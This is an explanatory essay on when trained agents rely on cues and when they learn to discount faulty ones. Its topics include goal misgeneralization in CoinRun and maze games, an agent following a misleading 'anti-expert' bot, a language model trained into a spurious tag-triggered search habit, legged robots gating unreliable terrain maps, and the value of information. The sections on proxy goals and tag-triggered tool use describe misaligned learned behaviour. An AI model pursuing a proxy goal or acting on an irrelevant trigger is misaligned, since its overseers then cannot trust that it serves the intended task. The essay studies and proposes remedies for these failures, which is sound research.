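During training, the cue failed only when the bot vanished, and the agent learned to cope with that. It did not learn to cope with a bot that stayed but took a wrong route. When the bot switched to an incorrect route halfway through an episode, the agent followed it. When the bot showed an incorrect route and then left, the agent kept repeating that route alone. Random errors did less harm, and the agent could still learn and remember the correct route with up to 30% noise in the bot's movements, although it had never seen a noisy bot in training. This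 shows robustness to noise but is little evidence that the agent can tell when to trust the bot, because a noisy bot still reaches the right spheres.

The agent could also have learned to solve the task without following the expert bot. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed version of the work, describes training in a small, empty world with four spheres. There the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the order of the spheres, and finally to work out the order itself by trying spheres and observing the rewards. For their main agent, the researchers prevented that last stage by making the worlds harder as the agent improved, so that following the bot remained the better option. Shah and colleagues tested this main agent. Because its training rewarded dependence on the bot throughout, their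 result is weaker evidence about agents that learn to manage alone. Such an agent should be hard to mislead, but only because it no longer uses the bot.

Bhoopchand and colleagues hypothesized that training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, would teach the agent whom to copy and when to explore for itself.

### A coin that moves

A simpler game shows that varying the cue can work. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

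An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moves and jumps to the right. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent's score stayed almost the same when the coin was invisible.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, even though this gave agents a surprisingly small incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident 55% of the time, it misses the reward in 45% of those levels, or about 0.9% of all the reward on offer. The variation also doesn't have to cover every position. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and these agents could then find it anywhere.

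Reliance on a cue was harder to train away in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents still relied on the location rather than the cheese until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, so the agent loses little by doing so. In the formula, ε was high but L was low.

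Langosco and colleagues also used the maze to test which cue an agent follows when reward does not distinguish between them. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape. For CoinRun, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, suggest that the agent learns to run right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions. The failures were consistent across training runs with different random starting points, so in these games the learner's biases seem to matter more than chance.

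Those biases can differ even within one agent. The CoinRun agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions next to the end wall, where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials.

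### A tag that meant "search"

The cues in these games had a sensible connection to the goal, but in *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with cues that had none. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions from Natural Questions, where search helps, and half were maths problems from DeepMath, where Python helps.

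The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model made eight attempts at each question, and training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, whatever tools the model used.

Yang and colleagues then added a tag to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. They tried three tags, each in its own training run: a made-up source line that mentions a web index, the label "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. In training, search was the right tool whenever a tag appeared, but the model could also tell this from the question itself. To find out which cue the model had learned to use, the researchers put the tags on maths problems and measured how often it searched. They used problems from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set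 of school maths problems not used in training.

| Tag | Search rate on DeepMath, without → with tag | Search rate on GSM8K, without → with tag |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index source line | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| "REFERENCE" label | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. For models trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

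Many of these searches did little damage. With the web-index line, the model searched on about 40% of the school problems, yet its accuracy was 83.0%, against 84.4% without the line. A model can run a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so checking or rewarding only the final answers could easily miss the problem.

Using the answer-format instruction, the researchers varied the share of tagged training questions for which search was the right tool. At 100%, the tag raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. At 90% and 80%, it still raised them by about 12 points, but at 70% the effect disappeared. One exception in five was not enough to break the habit, whereas moving the coin in one level in fifty largely did so in CoinRun. The formula suggests why, since an agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward for the level, while a needless search often doesn't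 reduce the reward. It does not explain why the effect dropped so sharply between 80% and 70%. That threshold comes from a single tag and one training run per setting, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

The shortcut did not form for every tool. When Yang and colleagues put code-like tags on the maths problems instead, such as the header of a Python notebook, the tags had little effect on how often the model used Python for factual questions. Python use rose by about 5 points at most, no more than in models trained without tags. The researchers note that over 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude from this that a shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use well, so agents may become more vulnerable as they become more capable.

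They also swapped the tags to check whether the code-like ones were too weak. Search-like tags on maths problems produced no shortcut, which supports the explanation in terms of learning. On factual questions, where the model had learned to search well, code-like tags raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 points for search-like tags. The training questions and the pairing were the same and only the wording of the tags differed, so the tag also had to suggest the tool. This is good evidence for the last step of the argument, because the model had learned its associations between words and tools in earlier training.

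The claim about competence is less secure. Search was the only tool the model learned to use better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of competence from that of any other difference between search and Python. Another possible explanation comes from GRPO, which changes the model only when attempts at the same question earn different rewards. If all eight attempts succeed, there is nothing to reinforce, however competent the model is. A tag may therefore become linked to whatever behaviour training is strengthening at the time. If so, a model that was already good at searching before the tags appeared would be fairly safe, whereas on Yang and colleagues' account it would be at risk. Training the model to search first and adding the tags later would test this.

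The remedy was to reward the decision whether to use a tool as well as the answer. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, was given the question, the tool and what the agent had sent to it, and judged whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. The agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary call. With this penalty, the tags raised the search rate by 0.3 points at most, and accuracy on maths generally held up or improved. In effect, the judge raised L by penalizing a mistake that had previously carried no penalty. But the published results for the penalty cover only maths problems, where search is never needed. An agent that had stopped searching entirely would do just as well on them, so it remains unclear how reliably the trained model still searched when it needed to.

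### An adviser whose reliability varies

If a cue that never fails teaches an agent to follow it blindly, the obvious alternative is to vary the cue's reliability during training. Ancone and Chen tried this with an artificial adviser in *Learning Structured Trust Policies from Uncertainty, Advisor Signals, and Agreement*, a student project for a 2026 Stanford course. The results are suggestive at best, because the project used simulated questions and answers and three training runs per method, but the design is close to the one needed to test this idea.

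Each episode consists of ten multiple-choice questions. The agent has its own answer to each, which is right about 78% of the time, and the adviser also gives an answer. The adviser's reliability is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for the whole episode, and the agent is not told which. The agent chooses one of the two answers and earns a point if it is right. Before choosing, it sees an estimate of its own chance of being right, whether the adviser agrees, whether the adviser sounds confident (which is unrelated to whether the answer is right) and whether the adviser's reasoning looks sound (a real but imperfect sign of a correct answer). It also sees the adviser's record so far, but this counts only the disagreements in which the agent took the adviser's side, so an agent that never takes advice learns nothing about the adviser.

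Ancone and Chen trained two versions with PPO. The "Heuristic" version received a bonus of 0.1 for taking the adviser's answer in the first three steps of an episode. The "Adaptive" version also had to side with the adviser at the first disagreement of every training episode, and it received a bonus of 0.7 whenever the adviser's answer replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Neither version had this help at test time.

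The researchers measured accuracy and a balanced score. The balanced score averages how often the agent keeps its own answer when only that answer is right and how often it switches when only the adviser is right. A policy that always keeps its answer or always switches scores 0.5. The first two columns average over five reliabilities, two of which (0.05 and 0.95) did not occur in training.

| Policy | Accuracy | Balanced score | Change in balanced score, reliability 0.2 to 0.8 |
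|---|---|---|---|
| Always its own answer | 0.780 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Always the adviser's | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 0.792 | 0.549 | +0.057 ± 0.050 |
| Adaptive | 0.773 | 0.637 | +0.069 ± 0.011 |

Adaptive was better at telling good advice from bad, and its results varied much less between runs, but it was slightly less accurate than an agent that never listens. The advisers' reliabilities explain much of this. Even the best adviser in training was right 80% of the time, barely more often than the agent. An agent that decided when to listen using only the adviser's exact reliability would ignore advisers that were right 20% or 50% of the time and follow those that were right 80% of the time. Its average accuracy would be 78.7%, against 78.0% for never listening. Reliability varied a great deal, but almost entirely within the range where ignoring the adviser was best. Ordinary reward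 therefore gave the agent little incentive to track reliability, and the Heuristic version mostly learned to rely on itself.

It is harder to say whether Adaptive inferred the adviser's reliability. Ancone and Chen take the rise in its balanced score from 0.2 to 0.8 as the sign that it did. But an agent that took more advice from better advisers would gain on one half of the score and lose on the other, so its balanced score might not rise. Heuristic's average rise was nearly as large, although it varied far more between runs. The two versions also used different learning rates, so the forced choices and the bonus may not account for the whole difference. Sample episodes are more persuasive, because in them Adaptive tried an unreliable adviser early on, found it wrong and went back to its own answers, while it kept following a reliable one.

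However, Adaptive mostly relied on how sound the adviser's reasoning looked. Taking the advice had a correlation of about 0.8 with that cue and about 0.2 with the adviser's record. The adviser's overall reliability had varied in training, but the link between sound-looking reasoning and correct answers had stayed the same. When the researchers reversed this link at test time, so that sound-looking reasoning meant a wrong answer, Adaptive's balanced score fell to 0.187 with an adviser of reliability 0.8. Going back to its own answers would have raised the score to 0.5, and the adviser's worsening record should have given it a reason to do so.

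Ancone and Chen interpret the collapse as confirmation that the policy had learned to use a sensible cue. But it is also another example of the anti-expert, in an experiment designed to avoid it. Varying the reliability of one cue can leave an agent trusting another cue whose reliability stayed fixed. To prevent this, a designer has to know which cues might fail. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation as the main difficulty with diverse training.

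## Learning to discount a faulty sensor

Legged robots offer a better chance to teach this skill. Their designers already know many of the ways a camera can mislead a robot, so they can include those failures in training. A robot that stops relying on its camera can still feel the ground with its feet. Some legged robots have learned to use their cameras less when the cameras fail, and a simple formula gives the ideal reduction.

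### How much weight a reading deserves

Suppose a robot has two estimates of the height of a step. Its map gives 20 cm, and the map's errors have a standard deviation of 2 cm, which is roughly their typical size. One of its legs has touched the step and gives 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. If the two errors are independent and neither instrument is biased, the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error is

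estimate = (x₁ ÷ σ₁² + x₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the readings and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Each reading counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. That is 1/4 for the map and 1/16 for the leg, so the map gets 80% of the weight and the estimate is 18 cm. If dust raises the map's standard deviation to 8 cm, its figure falls to 1/64. The leg now gets 80% of the weight and the estimate is 12 cm.

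Keeping the old weights in the dust would be worse than ignoring the map. The expected squared error would be 41.6, compared with 16 for the leg alone and 12.8 for the new weights. If the map is dusty half the time, the average squared error is 8.0 for a robot that adjusts its weights and 10.9 for one that uses the best fixed weights, which give the map 32%. Training can reward the lower error if the robot has some way to tell when the map is dusty.

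The gap between the two readings is evidence about whether the map is dusty. With a good map, the gap has a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm, so a gap of 10 cm is unusual. With a dusty map, the standard deviation is about 8.9 cm, and a gap of 10 cm is ordinary. If both conditions were equally likely beforehand and the errors follow a bell curve, a 10 cm gap raises the probability of dust to 0.77. Weighting the two answers, 18 cm for a good map and 12 cm for a dusty one, by their probabilities gives 13.4 cm. A robot with a memory can repeat this at every step and become surer whether its map is dusty.

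### What reward alone can teach

According to *Learning multisensory cue integration*, conventional models of how brains combine the senses use the same kind of weighted sum. In *Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning*, Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011) tested whether a simulated learner could learn the weights from reward. The learner received a noisy visual signal and a noisy auditory signal from an object and had to turn towards it. It earned the most for turning to the exact position, less for a near miss and nothing for a large error. A small neural network estimated the reward for each possible turn, without information about how noisy the signals were. After 100,000 training trials, the learner's errors closely matched those of an ideal observer that knew both noise levels.

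When the researchers put the sight and the sound in different places, the learner's judgement moved closer to the sight as the visual noise decreased. But they trained and tested the network at one noise level at a time, so each version needed only a fixed weight. Another of their experiments comes closer to discounting. Visual noise was low in the centre and increased towards the edges, as in human sight, and one network learned to rely mostly on vision near the centre, mostly on hearing at the edges, and on a mixture in between. It could do this because a signal's position also indicated how noisy vision was there.

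Weisswange and colleagues also changed the visual noise during training, and the learner soon returned to nearly ideal performance. The network's weights were still changing, so this shows that it can relearn quickly, but not that it can adapt after training ends.

In a harder version, the sight and the sound sometimes came from different objects, so combining them could point the learner at an empty spot between the two. The learner earned 46.6% of the maximum reward. An observer that always combined the signals earned 37.9%, and one that always used only the better signal earned 41.6%. The ideal observer, which weighs the possibilities of one object and two by their probabilities, as in the calculation that gave 13.4 cm, earned 47.9%. Reward had therefore taught the learner nearly the right response when the signals disagreed. *Reward Maximization Justifies the Transition from Sensory Selection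 at Childhood* (Daee, Mirian and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2014) also trains a learner by reward, but gives it a built-in statistical test for choosing the most informative source.

Weisswange's learner had no memory, so it could use only the clues in the current signals. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied recurrent networks, which have memory, trained on many versions of a task. In four of their tasks, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines. The machines' payouts changed from one episode to the next, and the network had 20 plays to learn about them while also trying to win. The trained networks earned virtually the same as an agent that applies Bayes' rule and plans perfectly. On ten prediction tasks, where the networks were trained on accuracy instead of reward, their predictions also matched the Bayesian ones.

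A sensor of unknown accuracy poses much the same problem as a slot machine with unknown odds. If a designer varies the accuracy between training episodes, a network with memory should learn to estimate it within each episode. This holds only if the network can represent the ideal policy and training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks simple enough to calculate the ideal policy, and they note that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

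Even perfect training of this kind can leave an agent unable to recognize sensor errors unlike those it met in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) observes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. An agent trained with a map whose standard deviation is always either 2 or 8 cm will treat every disagreement with the map as one of those two cases. If the map was always good in training, the agent in effect assigns zero probability to a bad map, and Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability however often the map conflicts with what the feet detect. The agent that kept following the anti-expert behaved as we would expect of an agent with such a prior.

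### Training ANYmal to use an unreliable map

The best-known robot trained to cope with bad maps is the four-legged ANYmal. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for it that uses both a map of ground heights, which the robot assembles from laser scans or depth cameras, and readings from sensors in its joints and body. These sensors don't depend on light, but they register an obstacle only after the robot has touched it.

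The robot's map fails in several ways. In snow, the stereo cameras picked up so little that the map stayed empty, and a reflective metal floor appeared as a trench. Deep grass looks like solid ground on the map, and an overhanging branch looks like a tall obstacle. When the robot's feet slip, it misjudges its own position and the whole map becomes inaccurate.

Miki and colleagues trained the controller in simulation, in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" learned by reinforcement learning to walk at a commanded speed over random terrain. It received the exact ground heights, along with facts that no real robot can measure directly, such as the friction under each foot and the force of each simulated push. The teacher didn't have to learn when to discount its map of the terrain, because the map was always accurate.

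Then a "student" learned to copy the teacher without this information. It received the body sensors and 208 height readings from around the feet, which the researchers had corrupted. They shifted the measured points sideways and changed their heights, with some errors redrawn at every moment and others constant for a whole episode. They used three levels of corruption:

- In 60% of cases, the noise was mild, as on a good map.
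- In 30%, each foot's readings had large offsets, as when the robot has misjudged its position or the ground is soft.
- In 10%, every reading had so much noise that the map was useless.

The researchers picked one of these conditions at random at the start of each run and again partway through, so the student had to detect changes. They also divided the terrain into cells with different height offsets, to imitate walking from firm ground into vegetation or deep snow. They started training without noise and gradually increased it.

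The student combines its two sources in a recurrent network. In slightly simplified notation, with p for the body sensors, m for features extracted from the map and h for the memory, its steps are

b′ₜ, hₜ₊₁ = RNN(pₜ, mₜ, hₜ)

α = sigmoid(A(b′ₜ))

bₜ = B(b′ₜ) + α ⊙ mₜ

The first line produces a provisional belief b′ and updates the memory. In the second, a small network A turns b′ into the gate, a set of 96 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each map feature. In the third, ⊙ multiplies each map feature by its gate value, so a value near 1 lets the feature through and a value near 0 blocks it. Adding the output of another small network, B, gives the final belief b, which goes to the part of the network that moves the legs.

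The gate resembles the weights in the formula for the two height estimates, but it need not equal them. Map information also enters through m in the first line, so the robot still receives it when the gate is closed, and the network could learn to discount the map without any gate.

Training minimized the sum

loss = imitation loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The imitation loss is the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's. The reconstruction loss is the squared error of a decoder that estimates the true heights and the teacher's other private information from the student's belief. This loss trains the student to store an accurate picture of the ground. The decoder also lets researchers plot that picture while the robot walks.

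Training a student to imitate a teacher under a squared loss leads it to discount a faulty sensor. When the student cannot tell several situations apart, it minimizes that loss by averaging what the teacher would do in each, weighted by how likely each situation is. If the map is pure noise, the best imitation therefore ignores it and uses only the body sensors and memory.

### ANYmal with a wrong map

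Miki and colleagues first tested the real robot on an opaque foam block that looked solid but could not support a foot. The decoded belief initially followed the map. When the foot sank in, the belief quickly dropped to the true height and stayed there after the foot lifted. They also tested the robot on a clear acrylic block, which the sensors did not detect properly. The robot walked as if on flat ground until it hit the block, then raised its height estimate and changed its gait.

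In a third test, the researchers covered the sensors, so the controller received random noise instead of a map. They then sent the robot up and down two stairs. It bumped into the first riser, revised its estimate and climbed. On the way down, its front feet landed hard, but it kept its balance and lowered its hind legs softly. With working sensors, it had climbed and descended the stairs without touching a riser by mistake.

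These tests show that the robot does not simply defer to its map, but they show less clearly whether it discounts the map afterwards. Touching the foam gives the robot strong new evidence about that block, so even a robot that always gave its map the same weight could revise its estimate there. A more specific test would put a second, identical-looking block behind the first. A robot that had learned to discount the map would approach the second block more carefully.

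The comparison with simpler designs gives more direct evidence. Miki and colleagues trained four students, one with both memory and the gate, one with only memory, one with only the gate, and one with neither. Those without memory failed to reconstruct the hidden information. The gate mattered less than memory. The squared distance from the teacher's action for the students with memory, on four of the ten test terrains, was as follows (lower is better).

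| Terrain | Small noise, gate | Small noise, no gate | Large noise, gate | Large noise, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.61 | 1.68 |
| Grid of steps | 1.44 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 2.21 |
| Standard stairs | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Rough ground | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all ten terrains, the gate reduced this distance by about 11% under small noise and 5% under large noise. Miki and colleagues conclude that the gate helps the robot use a good map and closes when the map is bad, so that the two designs then behave alike. The averages fit this conclusion, although on rough ground and two similar terrains the gate helped more under large noise. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there was only one student per design. The student without a gate did almost as well with a bad map, so the ability to discount a bad map came mainly from memory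 and from training on corrupted maps.

An earlier controller that walked by touch alone began to fail at steps of 20 cm, while the new one, which also used the map, reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm and walked twice as fast on flat ground. The robot also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling. It took 78 minutes, two minutes more than a hiking planner suggests for people, and stopped only for new batteries and a detached shoe.

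### What the reward did and did not teach

ANYmal is often good evidence that a trained agent can discount a faulty sensor, but weaker evidence that it can learn to do so from reward. The teacher learned to walk from reward, then supplied the student with the correct action at every moment. The student learned when to rely on its map from those actions and from a decoder trained on the true terrain. A robot learning only from reward would have to infer from a stumble that its map had been wrong.

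The researchers also chose which faults to simulate. They did not model snow, fog or vegetation directly, but they had seen how these affect a map and reproduced the effects. The robot's success outdoors shows that these imitations were good enough, but it is weaker evidence of how the robot would handle faults that nobody had thought of.

A policy that copies a teacher with perfect terrain information also doesn't learn to check uncertain ground. Miki and colleagues explain that when the far side of an edge is hidden, the policy acts as if the ground continues, so the robot might step off and fall. They suggest that a future version could estimate its uncertainty explicitly and feel for the ground with a foot when that uncertainty is high. The teacher could not have demonstrated this because it always had the true position of the ground and didn't need to probe.

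The choice of imitation was largely practical. Van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023) note that learning to walk on rough terrain directly by reinforcement learning had taken too long in earlier work. Their paper, *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, transferred ANYmal's encoder, gate and noise levels to a simulated two-legged robot. Imitation is still used on much faster robots. The robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reaches 6 metres per second while jumping down stairs, and its vision network learned to copy one that received the true ground heights.

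But training can rely more on reward. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning throughout to train controllers for a newer ANYmal and a humanoid, first with perfect maps and then with noise and drift. A version trained with noise from the start learned less well. The finished controllers crossed an unfamiliar simulated obstacle course every time, despite disturbances and uncertain readings. This is good evidence of robustness, but He and colleagues did not vary the noise to measure how much the controllers' reliance on the map changed with it.

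### Faults that were absent from training

A robot may have learned to recognize bad readings in general or only the kinds it met in training. Tests with new faults can help show which, and several groups ran such tests in 2026.

*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) reports tests with faults more severe than any in training. These were more severe versions of familiar faults, which are an easier test than unfamiliar ones. Deleting depth points or replacing them with random ones did not lower the robot's success rate, and sometimes raised it slightly. The researchers suggest that having fewer good points leaves more of the map uncertain, which makes the policy more cautious. When they disabled the upper front camera, the robot still handled most terrains but struggled to climb high obstacles.

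Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tried faults of a new kind on a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their teacher learned by reward with its map features set to zero at random times, so it learned to walk both with and without them. The student predicts those features from a depth camera and also estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. For a true value z, a prediction ẑ and an estimated log-variance ℓ, the loss is

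½ × [(z − ẑ)² × e^(−ℓ) + ℓ]

Raising ℓ reduces the loss from a large error but adds a penalty, and the average loss is lowest when e^ℓ equals the expected squared error. The student therefore learns to estimate the variance needed for ideal weighting.

Wang and colleagues feed the estimated variance to a gate that turns the visual features fully on or off, rather than using it as a weight. The teacher had either complete features or none, so intermediate values would be unfamiliar to the policy. The researchers trained the gate with labels that marked which images they had corrupted. The gate needs this extra training because high variance doesn't always indicate a fault. The variance also rose when the robot was in mid-air over a gap, where the camera was working but the edge had left its view.

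In simulation, learning to walk without the map mattered more than having an explicit fault detector. Under strong corruption of the kinds used in training, the robot crossed each of five terrains in 95 to 100% of trials, and in 73 to 96% without the variance estimate and the gate. It failed every trial when its teacher had never practised walking without the map.

The gate also rejected two patterns absent from training, stripes and ellipses that resemble reflections, and it stayed open for clean images. Wang and colleagues tested the real robot with a covered lens, a flashlight, a waving mirror and several artificial faults, running five trials for each combination of terrain and speed. The robot failed only on stairs with strong artificial motion blur, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. Blur may be harder to recognize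 because a blurred image looks more like a normal one than a blocked image does.

Switching the camera off also discards whatever is still usable in a damaged image. *CAP* (2026) presents a humanoid controller that tries to recover this information. The policy learns from reward while receiving corrupted images, and a separate network learns to reconstruct the clean image. In simulation with heavy but partial corruption, the robot succeeded in 97.9% of trials. Another controller, trained on the same corruption but without the reconstruction task, succeeded in 47.6%. The two differ in other ways, but the new controller still reached 89.2% without its special noise training. In this comparison, then, exposure to bad readings was not enough by itself and did not account for most of the advantage.

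The same comparison included a controller that switches between walking with vision and walking blind. It was modeled on RENet, a system for four-legged robots. According to *CAP*, RENet switches to body sensors when a neural network can no longer reconstruct the camera image well. A check like this could in principle catch faults that nobody simulated, because it depends only on the image being unfamiliar to the network. But under partial corruption, the switching controller succeeded in 80.6% of stair trials and in none of the trials with platforms, gaps or hurdles. This version had been trained with only ordinary sensor noise, which partly explains its low score.

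On the real humanoid, the reconstructing controller completed 19 of 20 trials with the camera partly covered. With the camera fully covered, it climbed stairs in all five trials but failed all fifteen trials on platforms, gaps and mixed terrain. Walking by touch is therefore a workable fallback on stairs, but at the edge of a gap the robot would do better to stop.

The robot also coped with glare from a flash and with outdoor vegetation, which affected the depth image in ways the simulated noise did not include. These results are encouraging, but glare and vegetation, like the stripes and the covered lens, visibly damage the image. A camera knocked out of position can produce a clean image that shows the ground in the wrong place, and *CAP* acknowledges that large errors of this kind may make its reconstructions unreliable. The foam and acrylic blocks posed a similar problem for ANYmal, whose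 map looked normal until a foot touched them.

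## Paying to check a reading

ANYmal never learned to probe hidden ground with a foot. Probing takes time, which is wasted if the map was right. A good policy would probe only when the information is worth the delay. A doctor who could order another scan faces the same choice, as does a language model that could run a second search.

### What a check is worth

The value of information is the expected reward of an agent that learns a fact before it acts, minus its expected reward if it acts without knowing the fact. It is the most reward the agent should give up to learn the fact. If the agent would act the same way whatever it learned, the value is zero.

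Suppose Ashton's dog can spend points to learn the true air pressure before it dresses, and ignore its option to wait. The dog leaves its coat at home if the pressure is high, expecting 6.40 points, and wears the coat if the pressure is low, expecting 2.80. After an untouched "high" reading, the pressure is high with probability 0.9, so a dog that checks expects 0.9 × 6.40 + 0.1 × 2.80 = 6.04 points. Without checking it expects 5.12, so the check is worth 0.92 points.

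| Barometer reading | Expected reward without a check | Expected reward with an exact check | Value of an exact check | Value of a second barometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High", untouched | 5.12 | 6.04 | 0.92 | 0 |
| "Low" | 1.84 | 3.16 | 1.32 | 0.36 |
| "High", forced | 0 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 3.48 |

For a dog that recognizes forced readings, checking one should be worth five times as many points as checking an untouched "high". Suppose half of all "high" readings are forced and each check deducts 2 points. This dog checks only the forced readings and averages 3.86 points on "high" readings. A dog that can't tell them apart expects each check to gain 2.76 points before the deduction, so it always checks and averages 3.32. If the deduction rises to 3 points, the second dog stops checking and averages 2.56, while the first still checks the forced readings and averages 3.36.

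The last column of the table replaces the exact check with a second barometer, which is also right nine times in ten and errs independently of the first. After an untouched "high", the second reading is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. If it agrees, the dog goes out without a coat as planned. If it disagrees, the two readings cancel out and the chance of high pressure returns to one half, but leaving the coat at home is still the better choice. A fallible check can therefore be worthless even when an exact one would be worth buying.

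### The tiger problem

The standard example of a fallible check is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain how a POMDP policy works. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

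Opening a door without listening is worth −45 on average. After one sound, opening the other door is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

The agent should therefore not act on a single reading, even though it is probably right. If a second sound agrees with the first, the probability that both are right is 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the door is worth about +6.7. If the second sound disagrees, the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either door. The best policy that Kaelbling and colleagues found is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. This takes 2.7 listens on average, and the agent has to remember only the difference between the two counts.

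The value of a check depends on what else the agent could do with the time, and the agent stops at a lead of two partly because it can then start a new game. In a single game, a lead of three would be better, averaging 5.2 points after the points deducted for listening, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. But it takes longer to reach, and over many games stopping at two earns slightly more per step (1.08 against 0.98).

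How much the agent should listen also depends heavily on how accurate listening is. If it is right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent needs five more reports for one side than the other before it opens a door, which takes about 15 listens on average. The agent loses more points on those listens than it then earns from the door. Opening the door is still its best choice, because it can't leave the game and the only alternative is to keep listening and lose a point each time.

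These calculations assume that each sound is wrong independently of the others. Suppose instead that in 15% of games an echo makes the tiger seem to be on the wrong side for the whole game. The second sound then always agrees with the first, so it adds no information. An agent following the rule for independent errors would listen twice, open a door and lose 6.5 points on average, in addition to the points deducted for listening.

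### Learning when to measure

Kaelbling and colleagues' agent was given the rules of the game, including the accuracy of its hearing. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, trained agents to decide when to measure without being given the rules. At each step, the agent chooses a pair of actions (a, m), where a is what to do and m is whether to measure the result. It tries to maximize the costed return, which is

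the sum over time of γᵗ × (R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(mₜ))

where R is the reward, C is the price of the measurement (zero if the agent doesn't measure) and γ is the discount on later steps.

Their algorithm, AMRL-Q, learns a value for every pair of actions in every state. It also counts how often each action has led from one state to another, and uses these counts to estimate the agent's new state when the agent doesn't measure. The researchers set the initial values slightly higher for measuring than for not measuring, so that the agent would measure often while it still knew little.

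In a corridor of 11 squares, AMRL-Q replaced all its measurements with its own estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. On Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice, it ended up taking 18.5 steps and 10.5 measurements per episode. Ordinary Q-learning took 14.0 steps but had to measure after every one. In a taxi game, AMRL-Q took 15.3 steps and 12.1 measurements, while Q-learning took 14.8 steps. In a simulated chemistry task, the agent heats or cools a sealed container to reach a target mixture of ice, water and gas. AMRL-Q began to give up measuring in this task after about 2,000 episodes.

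In these tests the same action in the same state always had the same result, so an agent that had learned the results had no further reason to measure. Krale and colleagues point out that AMRL-Q ends up not measuring even when measuring would be worthwhile. It updates the values of measuring and not measuring together, using the same reward and the same next state. The two values then differ only by the penalty for measuring, so measuring always looks worse. A measurement helps by allowing a better choice at the next step, but this update credits that benefit to both options.

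Act-Then-Measure, which Krale and colleagues propose instead, keeps a belief about the current state and calculates a "measuring value":

MV(b, a) = −c + γ × Σₛ b′(s) × [best value in s − value in s of the action chosen without looking]

Here c is the penalty for measuring and b′ is the predicted belief after action a. The bracket is what the agent would gain from knowing that it is in state s. The measuring value is therefore the value of information, discounted by one step, minus c. The agent measures unless this value is negative.

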